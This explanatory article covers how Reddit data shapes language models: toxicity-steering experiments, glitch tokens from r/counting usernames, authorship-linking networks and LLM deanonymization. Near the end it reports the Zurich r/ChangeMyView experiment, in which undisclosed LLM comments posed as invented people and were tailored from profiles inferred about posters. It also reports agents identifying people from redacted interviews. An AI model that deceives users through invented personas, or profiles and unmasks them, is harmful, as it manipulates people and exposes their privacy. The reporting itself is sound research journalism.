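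As one would expect, the models produced more toxic text as the share of 4chan rose to 20%. But they also became better at recognising toxicity, and a moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved their general knowledge. The results were more surprising when the team tried to make the models polite. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10%. Toxicity is a classifier's average rating, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts about groups such as ethnic minorities. I calculated perplexity on ordinary web text from the paper's loss figures.

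| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Perplexity, no 4chan | Perplexity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 | 15.0 | 15.3 |

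Steering means shifting the numbers inside the network, as it writes, away from the direction that represents toxicity. Li and colleagues explain why 4chan text helps with a measure they call entanglement. Each concept i has a direction in the network, a vector vᵢ of length one, and its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Suppose the direction for insults has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for slang. Pushing the model 10 units away from insults also pushes it 8 units away from slang, which damages harmless writing. In a toy network, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. A model trained on very little abusive text may therefore have no clean direction for abuse. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal state identified toxic text slightly more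 accurately when the training data included 4chan.

The gain depends heavily on the treatment. Weak steering more than halved toxicity and barely raised perplexity, but strong steering nearly doubled the perplexity of the 4chan model. With ordinary fine-tuning, which BlenderBot used, the 4chan text helped by less than two points. Beyond 10%, more 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again.

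### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Li and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bad text | abusive posts from 4chan | short, very popular posts from X |
| Stage of training | from the start, mixed with web pages | after the model was finished |
| Share of the mix | 0% to 25% | 0% to 100% |
| Amount of good text | constant | falls as junk rises |
| Main measure | toxicity after correction | reasoning, long texts and safety |

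The share of bad text explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues got their best results with around 10% bad text, and Xing and colleagues found almost no difference between 0% and 20% junk on any of the three tests above. The alarming figures come from mixes that were at least half junk. The stage of training probably also matters. A model trained on bad text among billions of tokens of ordinary prose can learn it as one style among many, whereas a finished model trained further on only bad text shifts towards that style.

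The two studies also measured different things, so both findings could be true of the same model. Li and colleagues did not test multi-step reasoning after steering, and Xing and colleagues did not test whether the junk data made bad behaviour easier to correct.

For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues compared a strict toxicity filter, which removed 29% to 35% of their web text, with a lenient one that removed 5.5% to 7.3%. The strict filter, which also removed much text that was merely badly written, generally gave better benchmark scores, but they chose the lenient one to keep enough text. They tested the models without any later correction, so they could not have seen the benefit that Li and colleagues describe.

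None of these experiments used Reddit data. They give little reason to expect harm from the Reddit data in a corpus like Dolma, where it is under 3% of the mix and every comment is long. Continuing to train a finished model on each day's most popular short comments would be much closer to the conditions that Xing and colleagues tested.

### Olmo 3: threads as flashcards

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes newer Allen Institute models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose main pretraining data no longer includes Reddit as a separate source. That data has 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from code, and the rest from mathematics pages, arXiv papers and Wikipedia. Some Reddit pages may be among the web pages. Size alone doesn't explain the omission, because the mix includes only 2.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia, far fewer than Dolma had from Reddit.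 Reddit has also closed the access through which Pushshift collected its data.

Reddit data appears again in the next stage, midtraining, where the model trains on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills. The team selected subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite pairs of posts and comments as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. The resulting dataset, Reddit-to-Flashcards, has 21.6 billion tokens. The team used 5.9 billion of them, or 101 million items of about 58 tokens each, which made up 5.9% of the midtraining mix.

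If the iron-pan thread had been on an academic subject, a model might have rewritten tern's question and oak's reply as a multiple-choice question, "Why is bacon a good first food for a new iron pan?", with the fat as the right answer and three wrong ones. This would keep the fact but lose oak's way of writing and moss's case for cornbread. The item would also be wrong if oak was wrong or if the model misunderstood the comment.

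The team measured the benefit by training a model further on 10 billion tokens, half flashcards and half web pages, and comparing it with one that received only web pages. The flashcards added over two points on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics, and three points on MMLU, a widely used exam in 57 subjects. These tests have the same format as the flashcards, so some of the gain may come from practice at answering multiple-choice questions. The *Olmo 3* team kept such data out of the main pretraining partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on test results.

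Reddit also influenced which web pages the model trained on. The team trained a classifier to score pages for quality, using four datasets as examples of good text, including ELI5, the collection of Reddit explanations. Within each topic, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The resulting web corpus has 4.5 trillion tokens, about fifty times the size of Dolma's entire Reddit collection.

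## SolidGoldMagikarp: Reddit usernames in GPT's vocabulary

Reddit can shape a language model before training starts, because developers first choose which strings of characters will be its tokens. In early 2023, two researchers found that several tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 were Reddit usernames, and that GPT models behaved strangely when a prompt contained one.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

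A vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, and GPT-2's has 50,257. Most developers build vocabularies with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, and joins them into a new token. It repeats this until the list reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the text comes from a small cooking forum and contains "tern" ten times, "pan" four times, "ten" three times and "corn" twice. "Tern" is common because it is a username, which the forum prints beside each of that account's comments.

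| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "tern" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | t, e, r, n |
| 1 | t + e | 13 (ten in "tern", three in "ten") | te, r, n |
| 2 | r + n | 12 (ten in "tern", two in "corn") | te, rn |
| 3 | te + rn | 10 | tern |

After three merges, the username is a single token, while "pan" is still three separate letters. BPE uses only counts, so it treats a name one account has spread across the forum like a word everyone uses.

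BPE also keeps the intermediate pieces. If the forum had no "ten" or "corn", "te" and "rn" would stay in the vocabulary but would no longer appear as tokens in the forum's text, because every "tern" is now one token.

### Tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe how they found the tokens by accident. They were grouping GPT tokens with similar vectors, and the same odd strings kept turning up nearest to the centres of unrelated groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these strings, it returned " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". (The space at the start is part of the token.)

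They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and retested the few thousand suspicious ones on ChatGPT, which left 374. They classed 241 of these as merely confused, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website", and about 133 as truly weird. The GPT-3 model replied to one of the truly weird tokens, "StreamerBot", with "You're a jerk." For others, it replied that it had not heard, gave another word, or spelled out something unrelated letter by letter.

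Some answers also changed between attempts at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that rounding errors decide between options that are almost equally likely. A reader replied that the same thing happens with ordinary prompts, so it may not be specific to the strange tokens. ChatGPT stopped misreading the tokens around 14 February 2023, apparently because OpenAI had patched it.

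Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, ran a more controlled test on two sizes of GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an independent model with the same vocabulary. Each prompt showed three strings being repeated, then a fourth for the model to repeat. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | 85 strange tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
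| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models repeated nonsense strings well, so an unfamiliar string alone does not cause the failure. BPE splits a nonsense string into short, familiar tokens that the model can copy one by one. But " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token, so the model must have learned that token to repeat it.

### The Hall of Counters

Members of r/counting count upwards together, one number per comment, in what *Counting Counters* calls a collaborative incremental game. Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found a file on GitHub that listed SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks and Adinida. The file apparently belongs to a bot that updates the subreddit's leaderboard, the Hall of Counters. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* adds davidjl123, whose name BPE cut to " davidjl". Six names from one leaderboard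 are unlikely to have entered the vocabulary by coincidence.

A username's token number shows roughly how common it was, because GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order in which BPE created them, with more frequent strings first. In the lists that Rumbelow and Watkins published, " davidjl" is number 23,282, ahead of " accessory" (28,207) and " phosphate" (46,926). " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" have consecutive numbers, 42,089 and 42,090, as one would expect if the shorter string hardly ever appeared without the longer one.

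Usernames make up only a small part of the roughly 140 strange tokens. Others come from the code of online shops ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline"), from logs of games such as Minecraft, and from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Two more, " petertodd" and " gmaxwell", are the handles of Bitcoin developers, and nobody has established how they got into the vocabulary.

Because the comments in r/counting contain little besides numbers, the names must have come from elsewhere, probably from the account name shown beside each comment or from copies of the leaderboard. One reader argued that the space before " SolidGoldMagikarp" suggests the names came from pages laid out for people rather than from data files. OpenAI has not published the text it used to build the vocabulary, so the source is unconfirmed.

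### Vectors that training never reaches

The usual explanation is that developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a username can be common in the first and almost absent from the second.

Each token has an input vector, which the network receives when the token occurs in a text. Training improves this vector only when the token appears, just as Google's ranker could learn a user's vector only from that user's comments. If the token never appears, the vector keeps its random starting values, unless the developers use weight decay. Many do, and it multiplies the weights by slightly less than one at each step. With a factor of 0.9999, an unused vector shrinks to 0.7% of its original length after 50,000 steps.

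In many models, each token also has an output vector, which determines how likely the model is to write it. Each training step changes these vectors to lower the probability of every token that did not come next. The model therefore learns never to write " SolidGoldMagikarp", but it learns nothing useful about how to read the name when a user types it. GPT-2 uses the same vector for reading and writing a token, so training does change its vectors for unused tokens, but only to make those tokens less likely.

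The well-established parts of this account are that the names are in the vocabulary, that they match the leaderboard, and that the models failed to repeat them. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, had the true token counts for OLMo v1.7, an Allen Institute model, and found that a token's vectors closely reflected how often it had appeared in training.

The mismatch is an inference for the GPT models, since neither text is public. The *Glitch Token Catalog* searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found that most known glitch tokens were rare there. For example, "EStreamFrame" appeared in none of the 20,610 files. But ".[", which is also on Rumbelow and Watkins' list, appeared in 20,604, so rarity does not explain every case.

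The reason the usernames became rare is even less certain. Readers suggested that OpenAI had filtered out comments that were only numbers, which is plausible but unconfirmed. ChatGPT sometimes treated the usernames as numbers, for example by turning " TheNitromeFan" into "182", which suggests that some r/counting text may have survived.

### Searching for under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo, who worked at the AI company Cohere, developed a method that finds under-trained tokens in any model with public weights. They first set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce and tokens that hold only part of a character. Then they rank the rest by how untrained their vectors look. For models with separate input vectors, they use the vector's length, since weight decay shrinks unused vectors. For models with shared vectors, they average the vectors of tokens known to be unused and measure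 how far each token's vector e is from the direction of that average, u:

$$C(e,u)=1-\frac{e\cdot u}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

If u is (0, 2), a token at (0.1, 1) has a distance of 0.005 and is highly suspicious, while one at (3, 0) has a distance of 1. Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% with prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. To check this shortcut, they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo and found 191 under-trained ones. Testing only the top 2% found 175 of them.

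| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI's own | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX | built from its own training data | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 | borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's, extended | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4's, extended | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The typical share was between 0.1% and 1%. These are minimum figures, especially for Qwen, where more than four fifths of the tested tokens failed.

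The table is the best evidence for the mismatch. GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary and training data came from the same collection, has very few bad tokens, while OLMo, with nearly the same vocabulary, has 18 times as many. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, so GPT-2's training data probably contained the name occasionally.

Land and Bartolo recommend building the vocabulary from text that represents the training data, and processing that text and the training data the same way. They also suggest converting every token to text and back to find tokens that text can never produce, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before the full run.

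### Newer vocabularies

Later vocabularies also have strange entries. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023) reports that GPT-4 read the name as "jndl" or "JDL". In GPT-4o's newer vocabulary, Land and Bartolo found tokens apparently taken from Chinese advertisements. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found tokens from pornography and online gambling throughout the Chinese part of the vocabularies of GPT-4o and several later OpenAI models. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (January 2025) described tests in which these Chinese models took " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

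Some odd vocabulary entries may be over-trained rather than under-trained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examined Qwen2.5 and concluded that its ethically troubling groups of tokens had appeared too often in training.

The choice of tokens can reduce the problem. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two vocabularies built from the same text that differed only in the last 10% of entries. The model had far fewer under-trained tokens when those entries were phrases of several words than when BPE had continued joining pieces of words.

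*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates, from 11.9% to 19.5% of the vocabulary across ten models. Each model is asked to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and a token counts as a failure if the model gets any of the three wrong. Llama 3.1 8B fails on 22,026 tokens, compared with the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Many of the 22,026 are probably well trained, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

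Tang and colleagues also tried to repair the tokens. Given "fortawesome", a model described a fort-building game, but given "fort awesome", it correctly described an icon library. Deleting the BPE merge that creates each bad token fixed 37% and 41% of the bad tokens in two models, but it broke 10% and 6% of the good ones, because BPE builds longer words from the same pieces. Their own method leaves BPE unchanged and replaces each bad token with the sequence of good tokens that works best in tests, which fixed 85% of the bad tokens and broke none of the good ones.

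### Why frequency filters miss the counters

Willison reports that davidjl123 posted 163,477 times in r/counting, about one post for every 10,000 comments in the 2015 release of Reddit data. Even so, the name ranked above "accessory". A larger corpus does not by itself keep such names out, because a vocabulary with tens of thousands of entries has room for strings that make up a very small part of the text.

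The chatbot developers' filters for bots and repeated messages would not have caught these accounts. The counters were people, their names do not contain "bot", and almost every comment is a new number, so no message repeats often enough to look like spam. A minimum frequency for vocabulary entries would not help either, because the names were frequent. A rule that requires letters or common English words would remove the comments. But if developers apply it only to the training data, after building the vocabulary, the names stay in the vocabulary and the model isn't trained on them.

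A single document can add several tokens to a model's vocabulary. StarCoder2 is a family of models for writing code, and its developers published the data behind its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several of its long tokens to one document that repeats a very long variable name. They suggest limiting how much any one document can add to a pair's count. If all ten uses of "tern" in the cooking forum were on one page and the limit were two, "pan" would become a token first.

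That limit would have no effect if each "tern" came from a different comment and every comment counted as a document, which may be how the r/counting names reached their totals. The limit would have to apply to each account or subreddit instead, which is possible because every Reddit comment record includes both.

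## Authorship models: when a username label identifies a person

Google's response ranker used usernames to learn what each account was likely to say. Other researchers reversed the task and trained networks to identify which account wrote a handful of comments. Both tasks use comments with account names attached. These names "in effect provide labels", as Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021) put it in *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

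Their purpose was moderation. When Reddit bans an account, its owner can register a new one and keep posting, and a model that identifies writers could detect this. But the same model could also link the accounts of users who were never banned.

### Recognising an account from 16 comments

A table of user vectors can't identify a banned user who returns under a new account, because the new account is not in the table. Andrews and Bishop (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*, instead trained a network that turns any short series of comments into 512 numbers. Its input is the text, subreddit and hour of day of each comment. The training data came from 120,601 accounts that had each posted 100 to 500 comments in August 2016. They excluded accounts with fewer comments because these offered too little evidence, and accounts with more because these were often bots.

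During training, a temporary final layer predicted which account wrote each run of comments. The program drew different runs from each account's history, so the network had to learn habits that lasted from one run to the next, such as odd spellings. Andrews and Bishop then discarded the final layer. The remaining network places runs by the same account close together, even if that account was not in the training data.

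The test covered 25,000 accounts. For each one, the network received 16 comments from the first half of September 2016 and had to find the same account among 111,396, each represented by 16 comments from the second half of the month.

| Information given | True account ranked first | Median rank of the true account |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, no neural network | 4.8% | 5,548 |
| Text | 15% | 88 |
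| Subreddits | 15% | 64 |
| Text and subreddits | 41% | 3 |
| Text, subreddits and hour | 44% | 2 |

The subreddit names identified people as accurately as the words did, and 16 names were enough to pick out about one account in seven from more than 100,000. This makes it more plausible that Google's user vectors stored favourite subreddits. Combining the names and the words scored much higher than using either alone.

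About 42,000 of the test accounts were new to the network, and it recognised them almost as well as it did test accounts overall. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the true account's position in the list, was 0.50 for new accounts and 0.52 overall.

### Contrastive training on a million accounts

Khan and colleagues then built a much larger training set, the Million User Dataset. It has more than 300 million comments by a million accounts, each with 100 to 1,000 comments between July 2015 and June 2016. On the same test, their network put the true account among its top eight in 51.2% of cases from text alone, compared with 29% for Andrews and Bishop's network. They also changed the network and the training method, so the extra data may not explain the whole gain.

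Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) used the same million accounts in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, which introduced a model called LUAR. They trained it contrastively, which means that each step pulls together comments by one account and pushes apart comments by different accounts. The program draws 128 accounts at random and takes two collections of up to 16 comments from each, with at most 32 tokens per comment. The network turns each of the 256 collections into a vector of length one. For collection i, the loss is

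$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot z_{i^+}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\,z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

where z_i is its vector, z_{i⁺} is the vector of the other collection by the same account, and the sum runs over the 255 other collections. Facebook's persona model used its other training examples as wrong answers in the same way. The temperature τ is 0.01.

Suppose oak's two collections have a similarity of 0.80, and the first of them has a similarity of 0.79 to a collection by fern and 0.60 to one by moss. If these were the only collections, the fraction would be 0.73. Nearly all of the remaining 0.27 comes from fern, and moss contributes less than a hundred-millionth. The low temperature therefore mostly teaches the network to tell apart accounts that sound alike. Once fern's similarity falls to 0.75, the fraction is 0.99 and the network has little left to learn from this example.

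Another approach gives the network both texts at once and trains it to predict whether one person wrote them. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026) compares this approach with contrastive learning. Processing the texts together lets the network relate their words directly, but it must run again for every pair. A contrastive model processes each text once and then compares the resulting vectors, which makes it practical for very large numbers of accounts.

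Using only text, LUAR ranked the true account among its top eight candidates in 65.6% of cases. Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained versions on Amazon reviews and on fan fiction, and tested each version on all three sources. The table shows the percentage of cases where the true author was in the top eight. Each test has a different number of candidates, so scores are comparable only within a column.

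| Trained on | Reddit | Amazon reviews | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1 million authors | 65.6 | 68.9 | 41.6 |
| Amazon, 100,000 authors | 23.7 | 82.5 | 36.4 |
| Fan fiction, about 25,000 authors | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.9 |

The version trained on Reddit reached more than 80% of the specialised models' scores on kinds of text it had not been trained on. The other versions did badly on Reddit, so Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that such models are not universal in general. They attribute the Reddit version's success to Reddit's size and variety of topics.

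The researchers have better evidence that dataset size matters than that topic variety does. A model trained on 100,000 Reddit authors scored 36.7% on fan fiction, about the same as one trained on 100,000 Amazon authors. Adding more Amazon authors barely helped. The researchers take this as a sign that Amazon's narrower range of topics was the limit, but the added authors had also written fewer reviews each.

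The Reddit-trained model is available for free on Hugging Face's *LUAR MUD* page, and researchers still use it. According to *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026), its features can also help distinguish machine-written text from human writing. Usernames can be used to train models that imitate a person and models that judge the imitation. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses LUAR to judge whether text that a chatbot wrote in a user's style sounds like that user. When the researchers tested LUAR on a collection of blogs, its AUC was 0.76 with one post and 0.96 with five. AUC is the chance that the model rates two texts by one author as more alike than two by different authors, so guessing scores 0.5.

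### Style against topic

An account's comments resemble each other in subject as well as in style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) examines LUAR-type models and states that "completely disentangling style from topic may be beyond reach". In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, researchers at Utrecht University tested how much it helps to choose carefully which comments by other people a model learns to tell apart from the author's own.

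Each training example has three comments, and the network must identify which of the other two was written by the author of the first. Suppose the first is oak's "Only if you rush it" and the right answer is oak's comment about pizza flour. If the wrong answer is a stranger's comment about football, the network can use the topic to choose correctly, since oak writes about food. If the wrong answer is fern's "Doesn't it stick?", from the same thread as the first comment, the network has to use another difference.

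The team used 2018 Reddit comments from 100 subreddits and built 210,000 training examples for each kind of wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would score 50.

| Wrong answers in training | Test: same thread | Test: same subreddit | Test: any subreddit | Style preferred to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authorship training | 53 | 58 | 63 | 5 |
| From any subreddit | 59 | 65 | 77 | 24 |
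| From the same subreddit | 68 | 70 | 72 | 32 |
| From the same thread | 68 | 69 | 70 | 42 |

The network trained with wrong answers from any subreddit has the highest score in the table, 77%, but it scores only 59% when the wrong answer comes from the same thread. It loses two thirds of its advantage over guessing, which suggests that much of its apparent ability to recognise writers came from recognising topics. The network trained on wrong answers from the same thread scores about the same on every test. LUAR and the network of Andrews and Bishop were also trained against randomly chosen accounts, so they probably rely partly on topic, and Google's ranker may too.

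The last column shows results from a test of whether a network matches sentences by style rather than content. For example, the network gets an informal sentence and must choose between an informal sentence about something else, which is the right answer, and a formal paraphrase of the original. Even the best network chose the paraphrase more than half the time, although the test is hard because a paraphrase usually shares many words with the original.

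The Utrecht team then grouped comments by their vectors to see what the best network had learned. In one group, 97% of comments had no final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% elsewhere. Another contained comments by people who write "i" and "didnt", and a third consisted mostly of comments with curly apostrophes. An apostrophe's shape often depends on the phone or program used to type it, so part of this "style" may identify a device. Controlling for the thread also leaves some clues in the content. As the team points out, a comment that mentions "my husband" and one that mentions "my wife" probably have different authors.

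A useful authorship model may not need as many accounts as LUAR's million. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes a newer representation trained on 63,184 Reddit authors, about 6% as many. Its AUC on authorship in a setting it had not trained on was 0.74, compared with 0.78 for LUAR.

*IDIOLEX* (Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to distinguish four degrees of closeness, rather than only same and different authors: sentences from the same comment, from the same author, from the same national subreddit, and from different national subreddits. The Spanish data has 49.5 million sentences by 557,168 authors, and the Arabic data has 1.8 million by 80,134. The model's similarity scores correlated only weakly with similarity of meaning, at 0.09 in Spanish and 0.19 in Arabic. In a Spanish authorship test on single sentences, the model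 identified the right author 31% of the time, and 38% after further training and with word counts added. An ordinary language model fine-tuned for the task was right 28% of the time.

### When a username is not one writer

Kantharuban and colleagues discard everything posted under the names "[deleted]", "[removed]" and AutoModerator, because these "do not belong to one consistent user". "[deleted]" covers everyone who has closed an account, and AutoModerator posts whatever each subreddit's moderators have written for it. Keeping these comments would train the model to treat thousands of different people as one author.

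Other usernames look ordinary but still fail as labels. A shared account puts several people under one label, and a person with several accounts has several labels. Both problems also affected Google's user vectors. An owner may sell an account, along with its age and karma, so the comments before and after the sale have different authors. Throwaway accounts, which people open to ask one embarrassing question and then abandon, are less of a problem because they seldom reach 100 comments and so almost never enter the training data.

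Contrastive training may pull different people's comments together whenever it draws a shared or sold account, but it pushes apart two accounts of the same person only if both are in the same batch. With 128 accounts drawn from a million, a batch that contains one of the two also contains the other about once in 7,900 times, so this second error hardly matters for LUAR. It matters more for the network of Andrews and Bishop, whose final layer distinguishes all 120,601 accounts at every step.

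Andrews and Bishop expected only a little noise of this kind and cited research showing that neural networks tolerate it. Nobody appears to have measured how much there is on Reddit. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* has limited evidence from Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Of 987 LinkedIn profiles that users had linked to their accounts, eight were linked to more than one account, and the researchers found four more second accounts. These users were open about who they were, so the figure is weak evidence about people who keep their accounts separate on purpose.

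Errors in username labels also distort the tests. If a model ranks someone's second account first, the test counts a correct identification as a mistake. But the Reddit tests may also overstate how well a model can link separate accounts, because they split one account in two and require the model to match the halves. Someone who opens a new account to avoid recognition may write differently there.

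Wikipedia provides a more realistic test, because its editors investigate each other for sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person uses to support their own contributions. Andrews and Bishop added a small layer to their text-only network, which was trained on Reddit, and fitted that layer on 72 of these cases. The network was right on 72% of 54 other cases, half of which the community had judged to be real sockpuppets. Two versions of BERT, a general language model, got 65% and 61%, so the network got only four more cases right than the better version.

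### Inferring attributes from comments

Authorship models compare accounts without describing the people behind them, but language models can guess facts about a writer from their comments. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2023) measured how well they do this. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

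The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, in subreddits where people were likely to reveal personal details. They spent about 112 hours labelling up to eight attributes per person by hand, with access to subreddit names and search engines. The language models received only the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95.2%. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex, and was 86.2% for location. Among the Llama 2 models, accuracy increased with size, from 51% for the smallest to 66% for the largest.

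The labels are the researchers' own readings, so these figures measure agreement with a careful human reader, who can also be wrong. Most Reddit users also reveal less than people in subreddits chosen for personal details. But the larger change is that GPT-4 did the work for about a hundredth of the money and in less than a hundredth of the time people needed. Few people would have paid to have thousands of profiles read by hand.

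Gjurković avoided the label problem by using people's self-reports. His dataset, PANDORA, has 17 million comments by more than 10,000 Reddit users. Conventional models predicted age with correlations of up to 0.7, much higher than for any personality trait.

### The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView announced that researchers at the University of Zurich (not ETH Zurich) had experimented on the subreddit's members without their knowledge, using attributes inferred about them. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, although the subreddit's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

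The researchers tested whether the models could change people's minds. According to the moderators' announcement, some comments were tailored to the person who wrote the post. A second language model had inferred that person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history. Other comments were based only on the post, and a third group came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had persuaded people in the subreddit.

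The researchers' draft paper reported that about 18% of the tailored comments earned a delta, the subreddit's mark for a changed mind, compared with 17% of comments based only on the post, 9% of the fine-tuned model's comments and about 3% of people's comments. Profiling the posters therefore added one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The researchers never asked the posters whether the inferred attributes were right, so they could not know how accurate the inferences were.

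Some comments were written as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The university later said the researchers had decided not to publish.

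The researchers, who remained anonymous, replied that they had read every comment before posting it to keep out harmful ones. They argued that the test was realistic only if people were unaware of it, and that the risk of malicious persuasion by AI made the question important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also pointed to their ethics review, but the university said its committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had given non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Reading the comments first might have made them less harmful, but the posters still had no choice about having a model profile them.

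### Matching accounts across time and sites

Attributes narrow down who someone might be. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested whether systems built from language models could go further and match accounts that belong to the same person. The researchers measured precision and recall. At 99% precision, 99 of every 100 matches that a system proposes are correct, and it can decline to propose a match for some people. Recall is the share of all the people that it matched correctly.

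| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments by one person, a year or more apart | 10,000 | about a third | near zero |
| r/movies and five smaller film subreddits | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |

The older method adapts one that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It needs structured data such as ratings, whereas the new systems work from ordinary comments.

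People who revealed more were easier to match. Among the film fans, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for those who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. The systems relied more on what people said than on how they said it, so the topic overlap that the Utrecht team tried to remove is useful evidence for matching people.

The results depend on a condition that seldom holds in practice, since in these tests the right answer is always among the candidates. The paper gives a formula for precision when only a share π of the people have a match:

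$$\mathrm{Precision}(\pi)=\frac{\pi\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot \mathrm{TPR}+\pi\cdot \mathrm{FMR}+(1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPIR}}$$

TPR is the recall, FMR is how often the system picks the wrong candidate for someone who has a match, and FPIR is how often it names a candidate for someone who has none. Suppose recall is 50% and both error rates are 2%. If everyone has a match, 96% of the candidates the system names are correct. If only one person in a hundred has a match, 20% are correct.

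A system can avoid this by answering only when it is very confident. In simulations where one person in 10,000 had a match, simpler versions of the system still found at least 9% of the possible matches at 90% precision. The researchers also estimate about 35% recall at 90% precision among a million Reddit candidates, but they extrapolated this from tests with at most 10,000 candidates and describe it as coarse.

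The researchers acknowledge that two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts belonging to the same person, and that people who link their profiles publicly may care less about privacy. They therefore expect lower recall in real use, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar.

They also gave AI agents with web access the harder task of identifying people outright. An agent named 9 of 33 scientists whose partly redacted interviews Anthropic had published, and gave two wrong answers. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand. The agent tests cost one to four dollars per profile. The researchers did not try to identify any truly pseudonymous Reddit or Hacker News user, and they have not released their code or data. By contrast, Andrews and Bishop published their code in 2019 to encourage beneficial uses, though they warned that their method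 could expose political dissidents.

### Removing names, dropping users, rewriting text

Hashing replaces a username with a fixed code, so that oak might become "7f3a" wherever it occurs. The code hides the name but still works as a label, because contrastive training only needs to know which comments share an author. Direct tests also show that the name itself matters little. The deanonymization researchers' system matched 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts after they had removed names, links and handles.

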